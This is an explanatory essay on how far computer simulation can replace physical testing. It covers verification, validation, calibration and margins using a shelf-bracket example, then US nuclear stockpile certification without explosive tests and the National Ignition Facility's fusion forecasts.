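# When computer simulation has replaced physical testing, and what this implies for AI-accelerated engineering

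## What does it mean for a simulation to replace a physical test?

Engineering simulation uses a computer to calculate how a physical object or process will behave. Structural engineers usually use finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the stress and deformation in each. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) similarly calculates the flow of air or liquid. A physical test is a measurement on a real object, whether a small sample of material, a component or the finished product. Engineers normally use both simulation and physical tests in repeated design-test cycles, in which they design something, build it, test it and revise it.

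Building things and breaking them is slow and expensive, and engineers have long hoped that computers would let them do less of it. In *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch (2003) attribute the pressure to test less to the cost of laboratory and field tests and to competition, which rewards whoever reaches the market first. They add that engineers can never test some events at full scale, such as the catastrophic failure of a nuclear plant's containment building or a fire spreading through a high-rise office block. How much artificial intelligence can speed up engineering depends partly on how far simulation can replace physical tests, because a design that software produces in an afternoon still has to wait for whatever tests remain.

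### What tests are for

Engineers run physical tests to discover unknown behaviour, to choose between designs, and to prove that a design meets a requirement. For example, a shelf bracket made of a steel arm on a plate that screws to the wall might have to carry 100 kilograms. Its maker might load one to see what happens. The arm might bend, as expected, or the screws might creep out of the plaster at half the load. The maker might also test several shapes to find the strongest for its weight. Once the design is finished, a buyer or regulator may want evidence that the bracket meets the requirement.

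Of these purposes, choosing is the easiest for simulation, because errors that affect all the candidates alike tend to cancel. A calculation that overrates every shape by 20% still ranks them correctly, but if the shapes fail in different ways, the errors may differ and the ranking may be wrong. Discovery is the hardest. A calculation can surprise the person who runs it, since the consequences of known equations are often hard to foresee, but it cannot reveal physics missing from its equations. For this reason, *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, a 2025 paper by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and other engineers from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and the German Aerospace Center, leaves "unknown-unknowns" out of its account of simulation error. According to the paper, safety factors usually cover these unknowns, and real certification projects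 might turn to physical tests instead.

Whether a simulation can replace a physical test as proof depends on who has to be convinced. American law on weapons purchases is unusually explicit about this. A report from the National Academies distinguishes developmental testing, which includes modelling and simulation alongside tests of components, from operational testing, which examines the complete system under realistic conditions before full production. A major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production without operational testing, and Title 10 of the U.S. Code excludes from that category any assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation. Simulation may still be used alongside physical testing. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) rejects simulation as a substitute for operational testing but discusses at length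 how it can help to design and evaluate such tests.

### Four degrees of replacement

"Replacing a test" can therefore mean anything from building fewer prototypes to never testing the finished product. It helps to distinguish four degrees of replacement.

| Degree | What the calculation takes over | What engineers still test | The bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer prototypes | Sorting designs during development | The finished product, in full | Ten shapes on the screen, two in steel |
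| Calculated variant | The difference between a new version and a tested one | The original version | A tested 25 cm arm, a calculated 28 cm arm |
| One test replaced | A single test that a rule specifies | Everything else in the rule | Overload by calculation, corrosion by experiment |
| No full test | The demonstration for the whole product | Materials, parts, sometimes older products | Holding up in a house fire: steel samples go into a furnace, but nobody burns down a house |

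Engineers now routinely use simulation to reduce the number of prototypes they build. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that simulation contributes to every modern aircraft programme throughout the design work, and none of this requires a regulator's consent. A regulator must consent when a manufacturer uses calculation instead of a test to show that a variant of a certified product meets a rule. Large antenna housings have been approved this way since the early 2000s on airliners whose type already holds a certificate. Engineers call this certification by analysis. The term also covers replacing a specified test on a new design, which is harder to get accepted. Where no full test takes place, the reason is usually that a law or treaty bans it, or that it is physically impossible or too dangerous.

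These degrees describe which test is eliminated. They don't measure how much a decision then depends on the simulation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has a five-step scale for that, from "negligible" to "controlling". The simulation's influence is "controlling" only when there is no other information, meaning no data from the real system or a similar one and no second model. Ample test data from similar systems in similar environments lower the level to "significant", even if nobody has tested the real system. So decisions about a product that no one is allowed to test need not rest on simulation alone, provided that very similar products have a long test record.

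NASA then considers the simulation's influence on a decision together with the consequences of getting that decision wrong. If the simulation is the only evidence, NASA calls for the full rigour of the standard when an error could cause at least a minor injury. If the simulation counts about equally with other evidence, NASA calls for full rigour only when an error could kill or permanently disable someone. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) takes the same approach to medical devices. In a summary of its standards, ASME (2026) asks for credibility in proportion to how much a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be.

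### The vocabulary, on a bracket

To calculate how far the bracket droops, an engineer first decides what to represent: say, a straight arm, rigidly fixed at the wall, with the weight at its tip. Next comes an equation. For this simple case the textbook answer is

droop = F L³ / (3 E I),

where F is the load, L the length of the arm, E the stiffness of steel and I a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. An arm twice as long droops eight times as far. A real bracket has holes, welds and curves that no such formula covers, so the engineer passes the geometry to a finite element program, which solves the equations approximately.

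**Verification** is checking that the program solves its equations correctly. One way is to run the plain straight arm and compare the result with the formula. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) describes another, which starts with a made-up bent shape. Substituting that shape into the equation gives the load that would produce it, and the program should return the same shape when given that load. The user also has to check how the error changes when the pieces are made smaller. If a method's error should shrink with the square of the piece size, halving the pieces should remove three quarters of it. A user who never tries a finer division has no idea how large the error is. Schwer, who chaired the committee behind the guide, suspected that skipping this step was the largest omission in the verification of structural simulations.

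**Validation** tests whether the equations suit the bracket, which verification does not. It compares the simulation's results with measurements of the real thing, such as how far some brackets droop when weights are hung on them. The measurements need care too. If a report states only the grade of a steel, the modeller knows the minimum strength that the grade guarantees, but the piece tested may have been much stronger.

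Suppose the program predicts 3 millimetres but the ruler shows 4. The error probably comes from modelling the bracket's fixing to the wall as perfectly rigid. Such a fixing is easy to specify but, as Schwer remarks, does not exist in the laboratory. The engineer can soften the joint in the model until the program also gives 4 millimetres. This is **calibration**, adjusting a simulation's parameters until it matches existing measurements, and it is a legitimate practice. But the agreement at 4 millimetres is no longer evidence that the model is accurate, because the engineer adjusted the model to produce it. Schwer recommends measuring the joint's stiffness in a separate experiment, entering that value in the model, and comparing the result for the whole bracket with measurements that were not used in the adjustment. Schwer would also keep those measurements from the modellers until they have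 finished, so that the measurements can't influence their choices.

Calibration can also hide a worse fault called **model-form error**, which occurs when the equations leave out or misdescribe some physics. If the engineer had softened the steel and left the wall rigid, the program would still have given 4 millimetres despite omitting the wall's movement, but it would have been wrong for the next wall. A faster computer or a finer division into pieces does not reduce this error. Only comparison with measurements exposes it, and Bekemeyer and colleagues count it among the most important sources of uncertainty in certification by analysis.

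**Uncertainty quantification** is estimating how far a simulation's answer may be from the truth, and why. NASA separates natural variation (no two brackets have quite the same thickness) from lack of knowledge (nobody has measured this wall), because more study can reduce only the second. In practice, an engineer repeats the calculation many times with different thicknesses, steel strengths and load positions, then adds an allowance for numerical error and model-form error. There can be many causes to account for; Bekemeyer and colleagues count twenty-one for the loads on an antenna housing. When one run takes hours, engineers often make the repeated runs on a **surrogate model**, a fast statistical or neural-network approximation trained on measurements or the results of a slower simulation. The uncertainty estimate must then include the surrogate's own error.

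### Predictive capability

A validated simulation has matched measurements over a particular range of designs and conditions, called its **validated domain**. Suppose the brackets in those comparisons had arms of 15 to 30 centimetres, were made of one kind of steel, and were mounted on brick. An engineer could still run the program for a 60-centimetre aluminium arm on plasterboard, and the result would look just as credible as the others. In its handbook on the subject, NASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers can use models to extrapolate in this way, and defines "limits of operation" beyond which the accuracy of the results is indeterminate.

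Yet engineers need simulations for cases that nobody has measured. If they had measured the bracket under the conditions in question, they would not need the calculation. The engineering standards call this use of a model **predictive capability**, a term Bekemeyer and colleagues take from ASME's guide and a standard textbook. It means using a computational model to predict the state of a physical system, including the relevant uncertainties, under conditions for which nobody has validated the model. When engineers replace a flight test with a simulation, they have no measurements from that flight to check the simulation against.

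Schwer puts more trust in a model's past agreement with experiments than Oberkampf and colleagues do. In Schwer's account, engineers agree beforehand on a set of experiments and the accuracy they require, and a model that passes can then be used to make the intended predictions "with confidence". Oberkampf and colleagues treat validation results as a historical record that a model reached a certain accuracy on certain problems. Engineers can draw inferences from that record about new cases, but cannot directly claim that the model will be accurate there. The inferences are strong for simple, well-understood physics such as smooth flow or the motion of rigid bodies, and weak for turbulent flames or fracture. Oberkampf and colleagues also point out that no general method exists for deciding how close a new case is to the old ones.

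The cautious view seems better, if only because Schwer's own list of unsolved problems includes how to quantify confidence beyond the range of the experiments. That problem was still unsolved two decades later. Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues wrote in *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2024) that uncertainty quantification needed substantial advances, and they placed the wider use of certification by analysis in the 2040s.

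In most engineering this difficulty goes unnoticed, because the validated domain covers the whole range of intended use. If a model has been validated for arms of 20 and 30 centimetres, its prediction for a 25-centimetre arm is probably reliable. Oberkampf and colleagues give the crash response of new car structures and the entry of probes into another planet's atmosphere as cases where the validated domain only partly overlaps with the intended use. They see no overlap for many systems whose failure would be disastrous. For those systems, they argue, calibration is not a convincing starting point, and the model must have matched earlier tests for the right reasons. Engineers usually build the case for trusting such a model by comparing calculation with measurement for samples of material, then parts, then assemblies. Good agreement on every part still does not show that the model can predict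 how the parts behave together.

### How much error a margin can absorb

An inaccurate simulation can still be good enough. Suppose the simulation predicts that the bracket will fail at 130 kilograms, and the bracket is required to hold 100. The ratio of strength to required load, which engineers call the reserve factor, is 1.3. The **margin**, the distance between expected performance and the point of failure, is 30 kilograms.

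If the calculation is good to 10%, the true strength is at worst 130 × 0.90 = 117 kilograms, and the bracket is acceptable. If it is good only to 35%, the true strength could be as low as 130 × 0.65 = 84.5 kilograms, and the same bracket, with the same calculated strength, is not. For a reserve factor R and a possible error u, as a fraction of the calculated strength, the condition is

R × (1 − u) ≥ 1.

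At a reserve factor R of 1.3, the break-even error is about 23%. If the error u is 35%, an engineer can make the bracket heavier until R reaches 1.54, or test some brackets to try to reduce u. The extra steel costs very little on a shelf, but on an aircraft its weight increases fuel use on every flight.

The error estimate is itself uncertain. Schwer's example of good reporting is a relative error of 18%, plus or minus 6%, at 85% confidence. If the bracket calculation overstated strength by 12% to 24% of the calculated value, the true strength would be between about 99 and 114 kilograms. The bracket would pass in the middle of that range but narrowly fail at the bottom.

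### What a run of clean tests can show

Physical tests are limited too, most plainly by the number of parts tested. Suppose each bracket has a probability p of failing under its required load, independently of the others. The chance that n brackets all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is about 30 or more. If the true failure rate were any higher, all n brackets would survive less than 5% of the time. Zero failures in n trials therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

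The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to use it, and Jose (2017), in *Rules of Three and Five*, applies it to quality control. Thirty tests without a failure give 3/30, so they cannot show that the failure rate is below about one in ten. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 brackets tested without a failure.

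Few products more expensive than a bracket are tested that many times, and on statistics alone, a single successful test rules out only failure rates above 95%. Engineers still trust small numbers of tests because they load the specimen beyond its requirement, choose the worst conditions they can think of, and understand the physics well enough to expect the next specimen to behave like the last. They too are using measured cases to predict unmeasured ones.

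Ten thousand simulated brackets are easy to run, but they don't count as ten thousand trials under the 3/n rule. The rule requires independent trials, and the simulations all share one set of equations. If those equations leave out the plaster, the screws will hold in every simulation, even if they would pull out of a real wall.

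## How has the United States kept nuclear weapons certified without explosive tests?

The United States exploded its last nuclear weapon in 1992. Since the mid-1990s, the heads of its weapons laboratories have reported every year on whether the weapons in the stockpile would work. Simulation is only part of their evidence, and the laboratories also draw on records of more than a thousand explosions. The government accepts their conclusions even though a mistake would be very grave, but this does not prove that simulation can replace testing. Specialists still dispute how much confidence the combined evidence justifies.

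### The end of testing

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 by the official count, about half the world's total. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, classes about three quarters of them as weapons-related. A new design typically went through around ten tests before it entered service. Other tests checked safety, exposed military equipment to the effects of an explosion, or helped the government learn to detect foreign tests.

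Political pressure to stop testing had grown since August 1985, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev paused his country's tests. The Reagan administration did not follow, and the Soviet military later forced Gorbachev to resume testing, but *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) credits the pause with a substantial effect on Western public opinion. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law banning underground tests after September 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the ban lifts if a foreign state tests after that date, as India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done. The United States also signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later, and it is unsettled whether the signature alone binds the country. The United States therefore refrains from testing mainly as a matter of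 policy, which a president can change.

President Clinton's 1993 directive extending the moratorium also called for other ways to keep the weapons safe and reliable. Victor Reis, then the Department of Energy's assistant secretary for defense programs, led a team with members from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their plan became the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress established in the defense act for 1994. Reis told Congress that the program could provide high confidence in the weapons "indefinitely".

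Frankel and colleagues put the programme's original price at four to five billion dollars a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme it replaced. Each laboratory received a new supercomputer and a major research facility. Spending on the weapons complex as a whole is now far higher. The House of Representatives' defence bill for 2027 would authorize $32.76 billion for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. That sum would also cover factories and work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

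### What took the place of the tests

The fullest recent public defence of the programme comes from George Miller, who took part in more than a dozen nuclear tests, helped to create the stewardship programme and directed Livermore from 2006 to 2012. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), Miller argues that certification never depended on explosions as much as people suppose. "Nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests", he wrote in 2022 and repeated in the 2025 paper. That sentence sounds stronger than his argument in the same passage, which is that tests were important but could never have been enough alone.

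The 3/n rule for clean tests supports Miller here, because the United States never tested any weapon often enough for the results to be statistically meaningful. With very few exceptions, the tested device also differed from the weapon in service, or the test conditions differed from those of real use. A test gave overall results but seldom showed why the weapon had behaved as it did. Experts also had to rely on calculations, non-nuclear experiments and judgement. When explosive testing ended, the laboratories kept all three and spent heavily on improving them.

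Records of the old tests became the main standard for checking simulations of a complete weapon. Miller recalls that in the testing era, modellers had to calibrate a simulation extensively to each test, and sometimes needed different calibrations for tests within one family of designs. Agreement reached that way proves little, as with the bracket's softened joint. Miller reports that today's simulations match all the tests in broad categories of warhead at once, often without significant changes in calibration. This is real evidence that the models have improved, because it is much harder to fit many tests with one set of parameters than to fit each test with its own set. It is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the modellers already know how the old tests came out. Miller concedes that no single approach to simulation can yet describe the entire record.

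Computing power has grown about ten-million-fold in thirty years, or doubled every fifteen or sixteen months. According to Miller, designers in the testing era knew of important physics that their machines could not handle, and today's simulations include it because faster computers can solve more complete equations. More computing power has therefore reduced the model-form error caused by leaving out physics that people knew about but lacked the computing power to include. It does not directly reduce the error caused by omissions that nobody has noticed.

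The laboratories also inspect weapons from the stockpile for signs of ageing and run non-nuclear experiments on materials and components. Depending on the problem, scientists measure the effect of age directly, study it at a smaller scale, or compare old samples with new ones. They use the measurements in both the simulations and the assessment. Miller cites the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory at Livermore that achieved fusion ignition in 2022, as evidence that the general approach can solve hard problems.

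None of these sources gives an exact answer, so the laboratories compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin, as the maker of the shelf bracket did. They have also tried to increase the margin at every opportunity. Schneider, a critic of the programme, argues that safety rules hinder this. Miller replies that the laboratories have used other methods whenever necessary. Outsiders can't check either claim because the details are secret.

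Experts then use their judgement to combine the evidence. Miller writes that certification has always been a statement of confidence by experienced people and is "not a proof".

### How far a design can drift

According to Miller, the approach is valid only as long as changes to a weapon are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and leave sufficient margin. The old tests thus define the approach's validated domain.

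For most of the programme's life, the weapons stayed well inside that range. The laboratories extended the service lives of designs the United States had already tested, and Miller compares the results to a refurbished Chevrolet from the 1980s. By NASA's standard, data from the tested originals make these calculated variants less dependent on simulation.

The differences may add up, however. In a 2019 article described by Frankel and colleagues, John Hopkins, a former head of nuclear testing at Los Alamos, and Sharp argue that ageing, remanufactured parts and other departures from the tested originals each add some uncertainty, and that together they could cause a failure that the stewardship programme would miss. They add that designers had to optimize the older warheads to fit tight limits on size and weight, so small defects can matter. Defenders of the programme answer that the parts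 which only an explosion can test have changed little, if at all. A list of the individual changes cannot settle this argument, because each change may be small and well understood even though nobody has measured their combined effect.

The question is becoming more pressing because the United States is moving beyond refurbishment. Miller writes that the programme is just beginning to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones but stay within a well-tested "design space". Such warheads would have much the same size, weight and power as their predecessors but could count as physically new. Miller expects the questions they raise to fall between those raised by an untried concept and those raised by an ageing weapon.

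The W93, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missiles, has entered engineering and manufacturing development, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026). The B61-13 is closer to the existing stockpile, since it is a variant of a bomb that has been in service for decades. NNSA (2026) announced in September that a factory had finished one set of B61-13 components seven months early. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would authorize two new nonstrategic weapons, the class intended for use in a regional war.

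Frankel and colleagues think the laboratories could probably develop two kinds of weapons without new explosive tests: simpler designs, and designs that the United States tested but never deployed. They are less sure about specialized weapons that differ significantly from current ones. No public source gives a rule for how far a design can depart from current ones before it needs testing. Oberkampf and colleagues found that engineering in general also lacks such a rule.

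### The yearly assessment

Since 1995 the government has required a formal assessment of the stockpile every year. The directors of the three laboratories each assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapon types in their care. The commander of US Strategic Command, whose forces would use the weapons, separately assesses their military effectiveness. All four must state whether the country needs an underground test to resolve a problem. By law, the secretaries of energy and defense must send these assessments to the president unaltered.

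Several groups examine the work before a director signs. The team responsible for a weapon presents its evaluation, a team from the rival laboratory presents its own, and an internal "red team" looks for faults. Miller describes the reviewers as true peers who have done independent calculations rather than merely read someone else's. Another panel of experts advises the commander. So far the assessments have concluded that no nuclear test is technically necessary.

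Rival teams can catch a mistake in a calculation, a careless assumption or a result that one group is too eager to believe. They are less likely to catch an error they all share. Miller points out that there may be several assessments but "only one set of data", so agreement between two laboratories does not count as two independent tests of a weapon.

Frankel and colleagues also object that the laboratory directors have an inherent conflict of interest, because their laboratories' finances now depend to a significant degree on their judgement that all is well. Most weapons scientists, probably including the directors, opposed a test moratorium before the stewardship programme began. The directors all supported it once large new facilities and budgets were in place. Frankel and colleagues find it improbable that directors are immune to pressure to certify. They want a standing independent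 review body, possibly under the National Academies, and a procedure for reporting dissent.

Frankel and colleagues do not show that any director has signed a false assessment, and they say they are not assuming a direct connection between money and opinion. In March 1992 Miller told a congressional panel that the United States was not ready for significantly tighter limits on testing. The 2025 paper concludes that the laboratories have since found ways to meet their responsibilities without testing. Miller may have changed position as the evidence improved, but the change also fits the pattern that Frankel and colleagues describe. An outsider without access to the secret data has little way to tell which explanation is right.

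### The case for testing again

Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (September 2025) that more than thirty years without tests have made American weapons less reliable. In passages that Miller quotes, Schneider writes that "virtually nothing is put into service without testing the finished product". Schneider adds that even builders of dams and bridges, who cannot test the real structure to destruction, often destroy scale models and design very conservatively. Schneider compares stewardship in most instances to putting new aircraft into service without flight-testing them.

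Schneider also maintains that nobody has demonstrated an ability to predict how the weapons would perform in their current state, and that nobody can without nuclear tests. Schneider says certification has become "a quasi-political exercise" and the laboratories have acquired vested interests. Schneider also considers testing cheaper, estimating that one year's operating cost of the laser fusion facility would pay for enough tests to assure the stockpile and even allow new weapons.

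Some weapons scientists share the technical worry. Hopkins and Sharp concluded that nobody had shown that stewardship could sufficiently replace the information from nuclear tests. Frankel and colleagues also cite Merri Wood of Los Alamos, who suggested that a programme without testing was "a religious exercise, not science".

The aircraft comparison is partly unfair. A life-extended warhead is more like an overhauled aircraft of a proven type than a new one, and Miller remarks that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed on their first flight. The comparison becomes stronger as warhead designs become newer. It also understates how much less engineers learn from a warhead in service. An airliner flies every day after certification, which shows its makers faults that the flight tests missed, whereas a warhead sits in storage or on a missile, and years of service never show whether the complete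 weapon works.

On 30 October 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that other countries had testing programmes and that the United States should start testing its weapons "on an equal basis", the Arms Control Association reports. The energy secretary then said the plan did not involve nuclear explosions, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Russia's government had already said it would respond in kind to any American test. A few months earlier, NNSA had said it saw "no technical reasons" to resume full-scale testing, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report reviews U.S. nuclear weapons test moratorium*.

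As of early October 2026, the United States was not publicly known to have resumed explosive nuclear testing. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) renewed the argument for testing in May and cited alleged Chinese tests. On 30 September, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects that experiment with the allegations against China. A week later, the American and Chinese governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

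A decision to test would also take time to carry out. The Biden administration set a goal of being ready within 36 months. Hopkins doubted that the country had any real readiness left, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment was obsolete or gone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress make sure any future test has a technical reason rather than a political one.

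### What the old tests turned up

The best evidence for Schneider's side is the record of unexpected problems found in weapons while nuclear testing continued. Frankel and colleagues report that 14 weapon types, a figure later raised to 15, had problems that required further nuclear tests after the weapons entered service. The higher figure appears in a 1987 report to Congress by Miller and colleagues.

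Nine of the original 14 weapon types came from the years around an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961. The United States carried out thirty tests in the month before that pause, ten of them in the last five days, and then hurried weapons into the stockpile while it could not test them. The other five date from later, and the report attributes them to a lack of sufficiently rigorous tests of weapons from the production line. After the further tests, officials judged the performance of 13 types satisfactory, and only one needed significant corrective action.

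Caspar Weinberger, as secretary of defense, said that more than a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had had reliability problems, and that explosive tests had led to the discovery and correction of three quarters of these. The Department of Energy listed over 1,200 significant findings of a defect or failure across the testing era, and more than 120 of them required redesign. Surprises also occurred outside the warheads. A senior official in the programme that studied the effects of nuclear explosions once told two members of the Johns Hopkins team that every major military system had produced surprises in its first underground test.

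The nine weapons from around 1958 show what can happen when a country rushes new designs into service without testing them. They support Schneider's argument about new weapons, but they are weaker evidence about old designs that the laboratories have studied for decades. Frankel and colleagues themselves caution against projecting the count onto today's stockpile, which has only seven basic designs. Miller likewise argues that many of the problems arose during the early development of the modern stockpile and are extremely unlikely to return. Simulations have since explained many of the old anomalies, including a mismatch with test results that Livermore first noticed in the 1960s and could not explain for several decades.

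Even so, the small number of faults found since explosive testing ended in 1992 is hard to interpret, because explosions revealed many of the earlier ones. Without explosions, the laboratories would find fewer such faults even if just as many existed. Inspections and non-nuclear experiments still reveal problems in parts and materials, but a fault that appears only when the whole weapon operates could remain hidden.

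Frankel and colleagues consider the history of surprises "simply too much to overcome". They reject the idea that stewardship can maintain confidence forever and think the country will probably need to test eventually. They still recommend against testing now, because they see no compelling need for it and expect that other countries would follow, which might restart an arms race and encourage more states to acquire nuclear weapons. They also ask whether 70% reliability might be enough where others demand 90% or 99%. Planners can compensate for doubtful weapons by assigning two where one would otherwise do. If each has a 70% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The calculation doesn't hold if both weapons contain the same design fault, which is the kind of failure that most worries Frankel and colleagues.

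### Miller's answer, and the risk that remains

Miller's main reply to Schneider is that the questions have changed. Until late in the testing era, the most serious uncertainty was whether a new concept, or a large step beyond an old one, would work. Today the laboratories mostly ask how age or a modest change affects a design that has already worked. Miller says that in every case so far, they have found minimal risk and judged that a nuclear test would not reduce it substantially.

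Miller makes the stronger case on cost. The laser facility costs about $400 million a year to run. The 1985 testing budget was $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, and Miller expects resuming tests to cost substantially more. Testing would also compete for money with the work the laboratories use to determine whether they need a test, which is funded from NNSA's $3.28 billion research, testing and engineering budget. Miller agrees with Schneider that weapons programmes have become too slow and expensive, but blames the factories and the way the enterprise is organized.

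In 1974 Miller joined a group working on a weapon that used some new concepts, for which adequate design tools did not yet exist. The weapon did not perform as expected. Miller took charge, and the group designed, built and successfully tested a completely different version in about four months. Miller tells this story as an example of good organization, but it also shows how quickly an organization can learn when it is free to test a design, see it fail and try another. The stewardship programme has no equivalent process for a complete weapon.

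Miller names overconfidence as the main risk facing the laboratories, and asks whether the people who judge the stockpile properly understand what they know and what they don't. In most fields, comparing past judgements with outcomes helps to answer this. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days, for example, is overconfident if it rains on only sixty of them. The laboratory directors have judged seven basic designs every year for about thirty years, which makes roughly two hundred judgements. None has been checked by a full nuclear test, so those years count as zero trials under the 3/n rule.

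The laboratories can check some of their predictions by forecasting the result of a non-nuclear experiment and then running it, or by seeing whether a new simulation reproduces the results of a past nuclear test. These checks would expose many kinds of error, but they do not show how often the experts are right about a complete weapon in its present condition, which is what the government needs them to judge. The experts also cannot rely much longer on remembering when nuclear tests proved them wrong, because the last American test was more than thirty years ago.

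Schneider's remedy would not supply a score either. Miller argues that a few demonstration tests would probably work as planned and could make designers more overconfident. The statistics partly support this, because a single success proves very little, though a failure would be extremely informative. The value of a test therefore depends on how likely the weapon is to fail, which Miller and Schneider disagree about. Miller accepts that a large programme of difficult tests, in which designers were allowed to fail, could deal with overconfidence, but considers it unnecessary at present and not worth the cost.

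Frankel and colleagues suggest that if the United States tests again, it should design each test to check the simulations as well as the weapon. Old tests often produced too few measurements to check a simulation thoroughly, and modellers filled the gaps with "fudge factors". A simulation that correctly predicted many separate measurements would be more trustworthy than one that predicted only that the weapon would work.

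Miller and the Johns Hopkins team both support a more modest step, letting outsiders with access to the secret data examine the basis for confidence in the weapons. The most recent such study Miller cites dates from 1999. A new panel could look for weak reasoning, neglected dissent and margins smaller than the laboratories believe, but it would have to rely on data from the same 1,054 tests.

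## Why did fusion simulations miss in 2012 and succeed in 2022?

Unlike the secret weapons assessments, the forecasts for the National Ignition Facility at Livermore are public, and experiments later tested them. The facility's lasers compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel to try to achieve ignition, which means getting more energy out of fusion than the lasers put in. Leading simulations predicted that the designs fired by 2012 would ignite or come close, but none came close. In late November 2022, a new model estimated that the next design had about an even chance of igniting, and it ignited on 5 December.

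The simulations improved between 2012 and 2022, but the prediction also became easier. In 2012 modellers were predicting far beyond existing measurements, while in 2022 they were predicting one step beyond a shot that had come close to igniting.

### Forecasts before the campaign

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), written shortly before the planned start of construction, concluded that ignition "will likely be achieved, but cannot be guaranteed". The committee had two main reasons. First, scientists had learned a great deal about ignition since 1990, and this had required only modest changes to the planned laser. Second, some simulated targets ignited with about 1 megajoule (MJ) of laser energy, and the new laser would deliver 1.8 MJ, so ignition seemed possible even if the true requirement was 80% higher than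 calculated.

The committee knew that the evidence had gaps. No code of the time could calculate the whole process in three dimensions from first principles. The experiments came largely from Nova, an older Livermore laser. Nova had about a fifteenth of the energy, judging by the timeline in a 2023 talk by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. Of the twelve milestones that the government had set for Nova, one had reached only half its target value. The committee decided that waiting for Nova to meet it would not add enough confidence to justify a delay.

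Stephen Bodner, a former director of the laser fusion programme at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in a 1995 paper that instabilities would prevent ignition. But the optimists prevailed and grew more confident as the facility neared completion. According to AIP's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016), the facility's proponents were offering "virtual assurances" of ignition by the time it opened in 2009.

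### Ten times too little

The National Ignition Campaign aimed to demonstrate ignition, "if possible", by the end of September 2012. The facility opened without most of the instruments that ignition experiments require. Installing and qualifying equipment took about half of the campaign's three years, according to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*.

When the campaign ended, researchers were about a hundred times closer to ignition but still a factor of ten away, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). They had also missed an intermediate goal, the point at which fusion reactions begin to heat the fuel significantly.

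The laser exceeded its design energy and the targets were better than expected, so the hardware did not cause the failure. Ten outside scientists reviewed the campaign on 31 May 2012 and traced the failure to the simulations. They were especially concerned that the codes were "of limited utility" in choosing the next experiments. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized their opinions for the government that July.

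Simulation normally works best for choosing between designs, but here the errors differed from one design to the next. Performance began to deteriorate under less demanding conditions than the codes predicted, so a change that improved the simulated result could make the real one worse.

Modellers had also been relying on heavy calibration, and had to apply an ad hoc correction of up to 60% to one important quantity to match the measurements. Better data on a material reduced the correction to about 20% shortly before the review, but Crandall still called it a substantial anomaly. In 2010, the first review in this series had advised the Department of Energy to compare the experiments with other codes besides the two leading ones.

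The reviewers correctly judged ignition in 2012 "highly unlikely", but several were too optimistic about achieving it within a few years.

Christopher Deeney, an official at the NNSA, told Physics Today that if the codes had been accurate, the campaign would have achieved ignition by then, and that its schedule had assumed the codes were a good guide. He was not worried about the weapons stockpile, because modellers could check the weapons codes against the many old nuclear tests. The fusion modellers had no comparable record at the scale of the new laser. Even so, Crandall later told AIP that the failure had made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from their test data.

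In December 2012 the NNSA reported to Congress that it had no compelling reason to think ignition impossible, but its administrator said it was too early to tell whether it was possible. A second government review, in May 2016, found that the codes "are not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence. It blamed the campaign's failures on poor management and on not appreciating this weakness. By then the NNSA was asking whether the facility could ignite at all in its existing configuration, and had set a 2020 deadline for an answer.

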